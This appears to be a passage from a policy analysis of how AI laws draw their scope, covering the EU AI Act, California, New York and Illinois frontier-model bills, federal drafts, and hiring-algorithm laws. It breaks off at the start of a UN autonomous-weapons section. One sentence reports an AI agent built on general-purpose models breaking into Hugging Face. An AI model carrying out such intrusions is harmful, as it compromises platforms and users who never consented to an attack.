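Wang and colleagues object that a general-purpose model's uses have no danger in common, and they also argue that such models are hard to evaluate. An evaluator can check a loan-default predictor against past loans whose outcomes are known, but a general-purpose model has no single task to check. Evaluators therefore rely on benchmarks, whose scores are often a weak guide to real-world performance. This weakens the Act's evaluation duty and makes a provider's rebuttal harder to judge.

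A model's generality can also be a misleading guide to its danger. Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model solely to find and exploit flaws in software. The model writes code, which the Commission counts as text, so it passes the 10^23 indicator. But if it does nothing else competently, it is not general-purpose, for the same reason that the speech transcriber is not. Some specialised biology models raise a similar problem. Conversely, a mediocre, harmless chatbot is general-purpose if it can handle enough tasks, though its provider has only the light duties.

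The drafters' main reply is that general-purpose models are built into many other products, whose makers need to understand them. Schwab and colleagues add that training fixes a model's abilities and that every product built on the model inherits them. For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, although the images may appear wherever people use it. A law that covered only individual products would have to deal with the same defect many times.

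This is a good defence of the lower tier, whose duties are mostly about passing on information. It works less well for the upper tier, where the danger comes from particular abilities and generality is only a proxy for them. Some evidence supports the proxy. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two general OpenAI models, rather than specialised hacking tools, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Soares describes this as the first reported case of its kind.

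The Commission accepts that some models below the compute threshold may pose systemic risk because of how many people they reach or the software others build around them. It can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose. A specialised hacking model would stay outside the systemic-risk tier, however dangerous it was.

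## Frontier-model bills in the United States

American bills on catastrophic AI risk also require a model to have general abilities, but the arguments over them have mostly been about size. Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that industry and government have mostly agreed that the most advanced systems belong in their own category. They have disagreed about how to identify those systems and what their developers must do. Sponsors usually changed the definition and the developers' duties in the same round of amendments, so it is hard to tell which change won support.

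### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that a later amendment added the cost test because critics expected cheaper computing to push more models over the compute threshold. If chip rents fell from $2 an hour to $1, training a model with 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million instead of $140 million, and the bill would cover only models trained with more than about 1.4×10^26 FLOP.

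The bill also applied to a modified version of a covered model if another company had invested at least $10 million in it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. At $2 per GPU-hour, $10 million buys about 7×10^24 FLOP. Under the EU's rule, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider when the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, $10 million buys about a fifth of that threshold.

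SB 1047 imposed heavy duties on developers. It required safety protocols before training, a way to shut the whole system down and an outside auditor, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill. SB 1047 also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A first offence could cost a developer 10% of the model's compute cost, or $14 million for a model with $140 million in compute costs.

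Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that SB 1047 passed the legislature with broad support, although Nancy Pelosi and other federal politicians from California had criticised it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered too little, because it ignored smaller, specialised models that might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and also too much, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

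The bill that Newsom signed a year later did not address these objections. It neither covered dangerous small models nor limited its coverage of large ones to risky uses. His complaints about scope may have been sincere, but he did not require a bill to resolve them before he would sign it.

### What changed in SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and replaced the cost test with a revenue test. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set that test at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. In September Wiener amended the bill again "to address opposition concerns", as the committee put it. Some of the amendments narrowed the scope:

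- The revenue test for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Models below the compute threshold dropped out.
- The definition of catastrophic risk gained exemptions, including one for information that is already public.

Others weakened the duties:

- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
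- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, and instead send the state confidential summaries.

One amendment weakened the duty to report a "critical safety incident" by narrowing the term's definition. Under the final text in Counsel Stack, the theft of a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) qualifies only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government has copied a model but not yet used it, the developer therefore has no duty to report the theft under that heading.

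The September text also covered companies below the revenue test. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told a hearing recorded by CalMatters that the amendments added transparency requirements for these smaller developers. The developers must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents. SB 1047 would not have covered a start-up that trained a model with 10^26 operations for $80 million, but SB 53 gives it these light duties.

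### Whose support the amendments won

The voting record in California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gives little sign that the amendments won over legislators. The Senate had already passed the bill 37–0. The Assembly's privacy committee approved it 10–0 before the September amendments and 12–1 after them. The two new supporters, Bryan and Wicks, had voted for earlier versions in other committees. The new opponent, Macedo, had also voted for an earlier version.

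The amendments were probably meant to satisfy the governor and the companies. Billen said they came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and other interested parties. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

Anthropic supported the amended SB 53. In its letter, it praised the bill's focus on large companies, but its objection to SB 1047 had been to the duties, which it called "prescriptive technical mandates". It also said that SB 53 would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did. That would make the law shallow by the measure that Downs and colleagues apply to treaties, although a legal duty stops a company from quietly abandoning a voluntary practice.

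The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups remained opposed unless Wiener amended the bill further. One of their objections was that it had become too narrow. They wanted it to "focus on model risk, not developer size", and quoted a warning in the governor's expert report that small firms can build risky models. Exempting small companies may remove their reason to object, but large companies can then complain that the law burdens them and spares their competitors.

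### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a different definition of a frontier model. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original and amended versions. The original version defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing to train, or one distilled from such a model. It applied to developers that had spent over $5 million on a single frontier model and over $100 million on frontier models in total.

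The distillation clause therefore covered less than it seemed to. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would not have reached the $100 million total. The clause mainly affected big developers that release small versions of their own large models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the distillation clause and both cost tests, and added California's definition of a frontier model and its $500 million revenue test. A company that spends $300 million on training but earns $200 million a year now escapes the stricter duties, while a model trained cheaply with more than 10^26 operations now counts as a frontier model. The definition of a disaster also widened, with the threshold falling from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50.

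Most of the changes to developers' duties were in their favour. The amendments removed the annual audit, the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and the act's whistleblower protections. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's usual 15 days, and created an office that can write further rules.

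### Illinois and the audit requirement

Illinois kept California's scope but imposed heavier duties. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California and New York had both dropped the audit requirement.

The bill lost few votes over the audit. It passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic throughout, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. TechNet, one of the trade groups that had opposed SB 53, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. Lawmakers kept the audit. They clarified who could act as an auditor and what an audit must include, but in response to concerns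 from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the audits. They also postponed the effective date to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

These cases suggest that weaker duties did more than narrower scope to win the governors' support. All three legislatures passed their bills by wide margins, and two did so before the main cuts. Newsom's objections about small models went unanswered, and Hochul's amendments to duties favoured developers more consistently than her amendments to scope. But Illinois shows that duties need not be minimal, since an audit was acceptable there when the law applied only to a few rich companies and did not let the state block a release.

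The evidence cannot settle the question, because no state tried SB 53's light duties with a much broader definition. The political climate also changed. In 2025 OpenAI was still complaining that regulation would stifle innovation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that this complaint was even weaker once SB 53 had lost its audits and applied only to the biggest companies.

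### How California's wording became the default

| State text | Models | Companies with the strictest duties | Strictest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, plus costly modifications | Any developer of such a model | Safeguards, audits, ban on unreasonably risky releases |
| SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Disclosure and incident reports |
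| RAISE, 2025 | Above 10^26 and $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Over $5 million on one model and $100 million in total | Audits, ban on unreasonably risky releases |
| RAISE, 2026 | Above 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Disclosure and incident reports |
| SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Disclosure, incident reports and audits |

According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the compute threshold matches the one in President Biden's revoked executive order. Three state laws and the main federal bills still use it. Those bills also copy California's definition of the underlying "foundation model" as a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

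Copying another state's definition makes a bill easier to pass. If Illinois uses California's definition, the companies it covers already know they are covered, and no other company has a new reason to object. The sponsor only has to argue about what the bill adds, such as an audit. A sponsor who writes a new definition may gain coverage, but makes new opponents and can no longer argue that companies can comply with several states' laws at once.

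Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework", while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are reasonable because the definitions have converged while deadlines, penalties and audits still differ. Even identical thresholds could produce different results if states count compute differently, for example by including or excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data.

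Shared definitions leave every state with the same gaps. When states choose different definitions, one may cover what another misses, and a developer that sells the same model nationwide has to satisfy both. New York's distillation clause, the only one in the three laws that covered distilled models, could have filled such a gap, but New York removed it by adopting California's wording.

### The case for regulating companies

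Dean Ball, who soon afterwards joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argued that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A law that applies to OpenAI because of its spending can cover o1-mini as well as the company's larger models.

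Some dangers also come from how a company operates or combines its models, rather than from any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm, or hire a saboteur. It might own a capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with it, which together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

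Regulating companies also avoids the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The law can require companies to report regularly on any major new abilities, however they label their products. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject covering models once they show dangerous abilities, because developers could then stay out of scope by not looking for those abilities.

One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that attempts would be obvious among so few firms. SB 53 counts the revenue of all companies under direct or indirect common control. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so read literally it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting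 mistake.

The trade groups' objection about small firms is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company-based law would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer for that case. They argue only that the leading companies would still need their own rules.

Another weakness of their sample wording is that it counts spending on models meant to match or surpass "typical human cognition", so a company near the threshold would have to decide which of its projects fit that description. Schuett found the same problem in definitions of AI that rely on human intelligence.

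The states have adopted only part of the idea. SB 53 applies a revenue test to the company and requires disclosures about internal governance and security. But it covers a company only if the company has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and the company's published safety framework has to apply only to such models. The law encourages but does not require incident reports for smaller models. A successor to o1-mini could still fall outside the main duties, even if the richest company in the field developed it.

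### Revenue and spending in the federal drafts

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, classified companies that had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP by revenue alone. Such a company was a frontier developer only if its revenue in the previous calendar year exceeded $50 million, and a large frontier developer if it exceeded $500 million.

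In July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dropped the $50 million minimum for frontier developers and added AI spending to the tests for its upper tiers. It totals revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months. The thresholds are $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending for large developers, and $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending for very large developers. The table applies these tests to three hypothetical companies that have each trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP and whose annual revenue and spending have stayed constant for three years.

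| Company | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer: $400 million revenue and $500 million AI spending a year | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large |
| Retailer: $50 billion revenue and $250 million AI spending a year | Large | Large | Frontier developer |
| AI developer: $2 billion revenue and $4 billion AI spending a year | Large | Large | Very large |

The July tests track the danger more closely, since a retailer's furniture sales don't measure the risk from its AI. They are also closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. But the spending total includes money for security and evaluation, so investing heavily in safety moves a company closer to the stricter tier.

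The bill's duties vary by tier. Every large developer must publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check each year that it follows the framework. For very large developers, organisations licensed by the government also assess whether the safeguards are adequate, which the state laws do not require. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately, and that the three leading developers have each retreated from or worked around their own commitments.

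It is unclear whether the new tiers won any support. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, already had a Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, on the June draft.

### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 threshold

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its compute threshold was 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, and its duties were weaker than the FRONTIER Act's in important respects. This made it close to the "broad with light duties" bill in the simple model above.

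David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Donald Trump chose as his AI adviser in late 2024, objected to the bill's threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

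Sacks was exaggerating, since most start-ups use other companies' models rather than train their own from scratch. But he was right about the trend, because 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 a chip-hour, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price is falling. A revenue or spending test could protect start-ups without raising the compute threshold, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

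Safety advocates attacked the duties instead. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the leaked bill would have let the government block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster. Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department but needed no licence, and the companies they checked could have paid them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

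The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The wider scope did not win over the advocates, because they cared more about the government's powers over a dangerous model than about how many models the bill covered.

### California's proposals of December 2026

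Two California bills introduced on 7 December 2026 would increase the duties on frontier developers, and one would also widen the law's scope. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses both bills, describes AB 1 as a tougher version of SB 53 with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. AB 1 would place outside evaluators inside the companies, strengthen enforcement, and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, as a catastrophic risk. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee when it considered SB 53, introduced AB 1 with the Assembly's speaker as co-author.

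Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 concentrates on developers' duties. It would limit the share of computing power they can devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in that research. State officials could adjust the limits over time. Mowshowitz writes that such a bill would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier.

Encode and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, are sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27. Some OpenAI employees have publicly welcomed the bills, speaking for themselves rather than the company. One who liked AB 1 had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its limits on research computing. Governor Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign either bill.

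AB 1 would test whether a narrow first law makes a wider one easier to pass. Its sponsors can amend a statute that companies already follow instead of starting again from SB 1047. If it passes, New York and Illinois will still have thresholds of 10^26, but a developer that offers the same model in all three states will have to meet California's stricter rules.

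## Automated-decision laws in US states and cities

Frontier-model laws bind a developer before anyone uses its model for a particular job. The Center for Data Innovation observes that another group of American laws defines its scope by use. These laws apply when software helps make an important decision about a person, so they can cover a simple scoring program and exclude a frontier model that nobody uses for such decisions.

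State bills call the decisions they cover "consequential decisions". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. Colorado's 2024 act also included legal services. Legislators have argued more about how much software must contribute to a decision for a law to apply than about these lists, because employers and lenders usually keep a person in the process.

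### Degrees of machine influence

Suppose an employer uses software that scores CVs and ranks the applicants. A recruiter reads the ranking alongside the CVs and chooses whom to interview. The table orders the main formulas roughly from widest to narrowest.

| Formula | Where | What the software's output must do | The CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Substantial factor" | Colorado, 2024 | Assist the decision and be capable of changing it | In scope |
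| "Materially influence" | Colorado, 2026 | Be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for example by ranking | In scope if the ranking affects who gets an interview |
| "Substantially facilitate" | California's earlier draft | Be a key factor in a person's decision | In scope if the recruiter relies on it heavily |
| "Substantially assist or replace" | New York City | Be the only factor, outweigh every other criterion, or overrule other conclusions | In scope only if the ranking counts most |
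| "Principal basis" | Virginia's vetoed bill | Be the main ground for the decision | In scope only if the ranking is the main reason |
| "Replace or substantially replace" | California's final rules | Settle the decision without human involvement | Out of scope if the recruiter properly reviews it |

Virginia's bill also used the phrase "substantial factor", but defined it as the principal basis for a decision. Two states could therefore use the same phrase, and one state's law could cover a tool that the other's does not.

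The middle formulas depend on the weights an employer assigns. If the ranking counts for 30% and seven other criteria for 10% each, the ranking outweighs every other criterion and New York City's law applies. But the employer could plausibly deny that a factor worth 30% is the principal basis for its decision. If it then raises the weight of work experience to 35%, the city's law no longer covers the tool either, though Colorado's still does.

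The definition in California's final rules excludes decisions made with "human involvement", according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. For a decision to qualify, the recruiter must know how to interpret the ranking, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to decide differently. A recruiter who approves every recommendation without looking does not meet these requirements.

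Even the narrow definitions may cover ranking software if the recruiter reads only part of the list. Suppose 500 people apply and the recruiter opens the top 50 CVs. Nobody has looked beyond the score for the other 450, so the software has arguably replaced human judgement for them even under California's wording. But an outsider cannot see which CVs the recruiter opened or how much the ranking counted. Nominal human approval raises the same difficulty in military targeting.

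### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when employers judge this for themselves. The City Council had already narrowed the bill before passing it. Vice's *Business Lobby Tries to Weaken Law Regulating Bias in Hiring Algorithms* reports that the 2020 version required software developers to test their tools before selling them, and covered age and disability as well as race and sex. In November 2021, the council passed a revised version one day after its introduction. The revised version made employers responsible for the testing and limited it to race, ethnicity and sex.

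Under the law, an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects different groups. In an example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, which gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84. Federal regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum.

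The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The department, which enforces the law, defined that phrase with the three-part test in the table. Proskauer's *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* describes the September 2022 draft, which also covered tools whose output was used to "modify" a conclusion drawn from other factors. The department dropped "modify" that December, so a tool is no longer covered merely because its score shifts a recruiter's opinion. The department later widened the rule's list of techniques, but this did not change how much a tool's output had to influence a decision.

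Employers had reasonable grounds for wanting a narrow definition. City & State's *NYC's law to prevent artificial intelligence bias in hiring is in limbo* (2023) reports their concern that a broad one could require bias audits of background checks. BSA's *Comments on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's* (2023) revised rules, submitted for the software industry, objected that AI auditing had no agreed standards and that companies could shop around for lenient auditors. In a comment on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, the hospital group NYU Langone reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, about 29 for each, and feared that giving ten business days' notice before using a tool would delay hiring nurses. Another commenter noted that a recruiter may skim a CV for ten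 seconds and leave no record of why they rejected it. A law that burdens only software could push employers back towards that method.

Civil-society groups replied that the definition let employers exempt themselves. In Government Technology's *NYC Set to Regulate AI Tools in the Hiring Process*, Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that no sensible company would admit that a machine's output outweighs everything else, because the admission would invite a class action. Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union made the lock-in argument from the simple model, that a weak law was no better than none because politicians would treat the problem as solved and move on.

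Under the city's test, a person's involvement does not by itself take a tool out of scope. The department gives CV screening as an example of a use that needs an audit, although a person makes the final hiring decision. Critics sometimes overstated how narrow the rule was. An audit executive told SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, that the law covers a tool that entirely automates a decision, and that employers can easily claim a person was involved.

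### What 391 employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early results, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

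These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might have sent its notice by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers who comply but cannot tell how many are required to. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

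The survey replies give better evidence about the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used covered tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Another published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not legally an automated employment decision tool.

Employers could easily conclude that their tools were out of scope, because the test depends on their internal procedures. Two companies can use identical software and have different duties because one gives the score more weight. The law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's own assessment. BSA had asked whether a company must keep evidence that its tool is out of scope when users can disregard the score, and took the draft's silence to mean that it need not.

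The definition was only one reason for the low numbers. An audit can give applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, while the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market fell below that level. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A broader definition would have covered more employers, but they would have had the same reason not to publish their audits.

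### The official audit

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

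Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published an audit. The comparison therefore shows weak checking of employers who accepted that the law applied to them, but it cannot show how many other employers wrongly decided that the law did not apply.

*Null Compliance* had reported that the city lacked the power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the city had this power and rarely used it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Without such a process, an employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't cover it is unlikely to be caught,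 since applicants rarely know how it weighs their scores.

### Colorado's first act and Virginia's veto

Colorado chose the widest definition. Under SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed with reservations in May 2024, a CV-ranking tool was high-risk even if the recruiter often disagreed with it. The act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's likely effects.

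Colorado's act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators could not agree on changes and postponed it to 30 June. According to Holland & Knight (2026), President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out the act as excessive regulation, a large AI developer sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department intervened on the developer's side. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

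In early 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a narrower bill, HB 2094. It applied only where the software's output was the principal basis for a consequential decision, and only to systems specifically intended for that purpose. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March, arguing that it would discourage investment and burden small firms without large legal departments, and that existing law already protected consumers against discrimination. A recruiter's ranking tool would often have fallen outside the bill, but employers and developers still covered would have had duties much like Colorado's. The narrower test did not address the governor's objection to having such a framework at all.

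A Democratic governor signed Colorado's bill and a Republican governor vetoed Virginia's, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. The comparison does show that narrowing a definition makes adoption more likely only if the person who can block the bill objects to its breadth.

### Texas's turn to intent

Texas made liability for AI discrimination depend on intent. Representative Giovanni Capriglione's HB 1709, filed in December 2024, would have imposed duties of care and required assessments for high-risk systems, much like Colorado's act. After businesses opposed it, he introduced HB 149 in March 2025. HB 149 prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that unequal results alone do not prove intent. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

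HB 149 applies even if the software played only a minor role in a decision. But it probably covers little hiring discrimination, because it bans only intentional discrimination and software often acquires a bias that nobody intended. Government Technology reports that Amazon scrapped a recruiting program after it learned to favour men. A similar program would not violate the Texas ban without evidence that somebody wanted that result. Other discrimination laws would still apply, as they did before HB 149.

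This compromise succeeded where Virginia's failed, and it went much further. It dropped both the assessments that employers disliked and the coverage of most accidental discrimination, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated.

### California's narrower rules and lower costs

The California Privacy Protection Agency could write rules on automated decisions without a new statute. Its early definition covered software that would "substantially facilitate" a person's decision. Under its *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, even a spreadsheet counted if a business used its formulas to choose which employees to dismiss.

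Businesses objected that the California Privacy Protection Agency was exceeding its powers. One comment the agency published argued that the statute allowed rules on automated decisions, while the draft also regulated decisions that people made with a computer's help. The legal argument is serious, but applying it strictly would exclude most hiring software from the rules.

The agency's board told its staff on 4 April 2025 to narrow the rules, and the staff released a new version on 30 April (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). This version covered only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. It also dropped requirements for businesses that only profile consumers for behavioural advertising (Bloomberg Government, *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*).

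The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed references to artificial intelligence from its rules. One commenter feared that companies would claim their algorithms were exempt because they were AI. The agency disagreed, because its definition includes any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decisions. The agency is right, and its rules support Schuett's view that a law can regulate such software without using the term "AI".

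California's privacy regulator lowered its estimate of ten-year compliance costs from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). Both figures cover the whole package of regulations, including cybersecurity audits and privacy assessments. Projected costs for the rules on automated decisions fell more sharply, by 83%, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, described those rules as "cut to the bone".

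The 83% fall in cost came partly from narrower coverage and partly from changes to what businesses had to do, so it does not measure how much coverage fell. An employer that avoids the rules by having a recruiter review each ranking saves money, but its applicants lose the right to an explanation of how the software affected the decision.

Governor Gavin Newsom had written that he was pleased with the board's decision to narrow the rules, and the board adopted them 5–0 in July 2025. Narrowing the rules therefore helped win support from the governor and the board, whose consent mattered most. But CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce and the main business opponent, still predicted significant harm to the economy. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, complained that lobbying by large technology companies had "significantly watered down" the rules.

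### Colorado's replacement

Governor Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing Colorado's 2024 act before it took effect. The new law still applies broadly, but it drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk programmes (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Companies that use covered software must instead tell people so, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review. The new law resembles the "broad with light duties" bill in the simple model.

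The new law is broader than the EU's AI Act in one way, because it doesn't require software to "infer" anything. It can therefore cover a bank's program that automatically rejects loan applicants using weights a loan officer chose. But it has many exceptions, including for fraud prevention, advertising and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. The law doesn't cover a tool that only summarises CVs for a recruiter, but it does cover one that also scores them if the scores affect the outcome.

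The original act's three main sponsors, Robert Rodriguez, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, also sponsored the replacement. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it. The new law's lighter duties will probably prevent less discrimination than the 2024 act would have, but that act prevented none while opponents kept it from taking effect.

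A California employer can now avoid the state's rules by giving a recruiter real authority over the software's ranking of applicants. In Colorado, the employer is still covered even then if the ranking affects the outcome, and a rejected applicant can ask for a trained reviewer who does not default to the software's answer. The employer has to provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company with 29 applicants for every post may argue that it cannot review them all.

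## The definition of an autonomous weapon at the United Nations

American states disagree about how much a person must contribute to a decision before a law stops treating it as made by software. Diplomats in Geneva have argued over a similar question since 2013 about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), roughly, weapons that find and attack targets without a person's help. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

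The talks began with a mandate to discuss autonomous weapons. Years later, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, delegations' proposals still ranged from a binding treaty to no new legal measures. In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, an article by supporters of a treaty, calls that mandate weak and blames a few highly militarised states. But the mandate let the experts work on a definition, which governments could discuss without conceding that there should be a treaty.

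Governments had good reason to argue about the definition, because a broad one could cover missile defences that some armies and navies already use. These can fire automatically, since an incoming missile leaves little time for a person to decide. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), some governments thought that the talks did not need a definition or would be better off without one. Because the talks required consensus, any of these governments could block agreement on a definition.

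### Three national definitions

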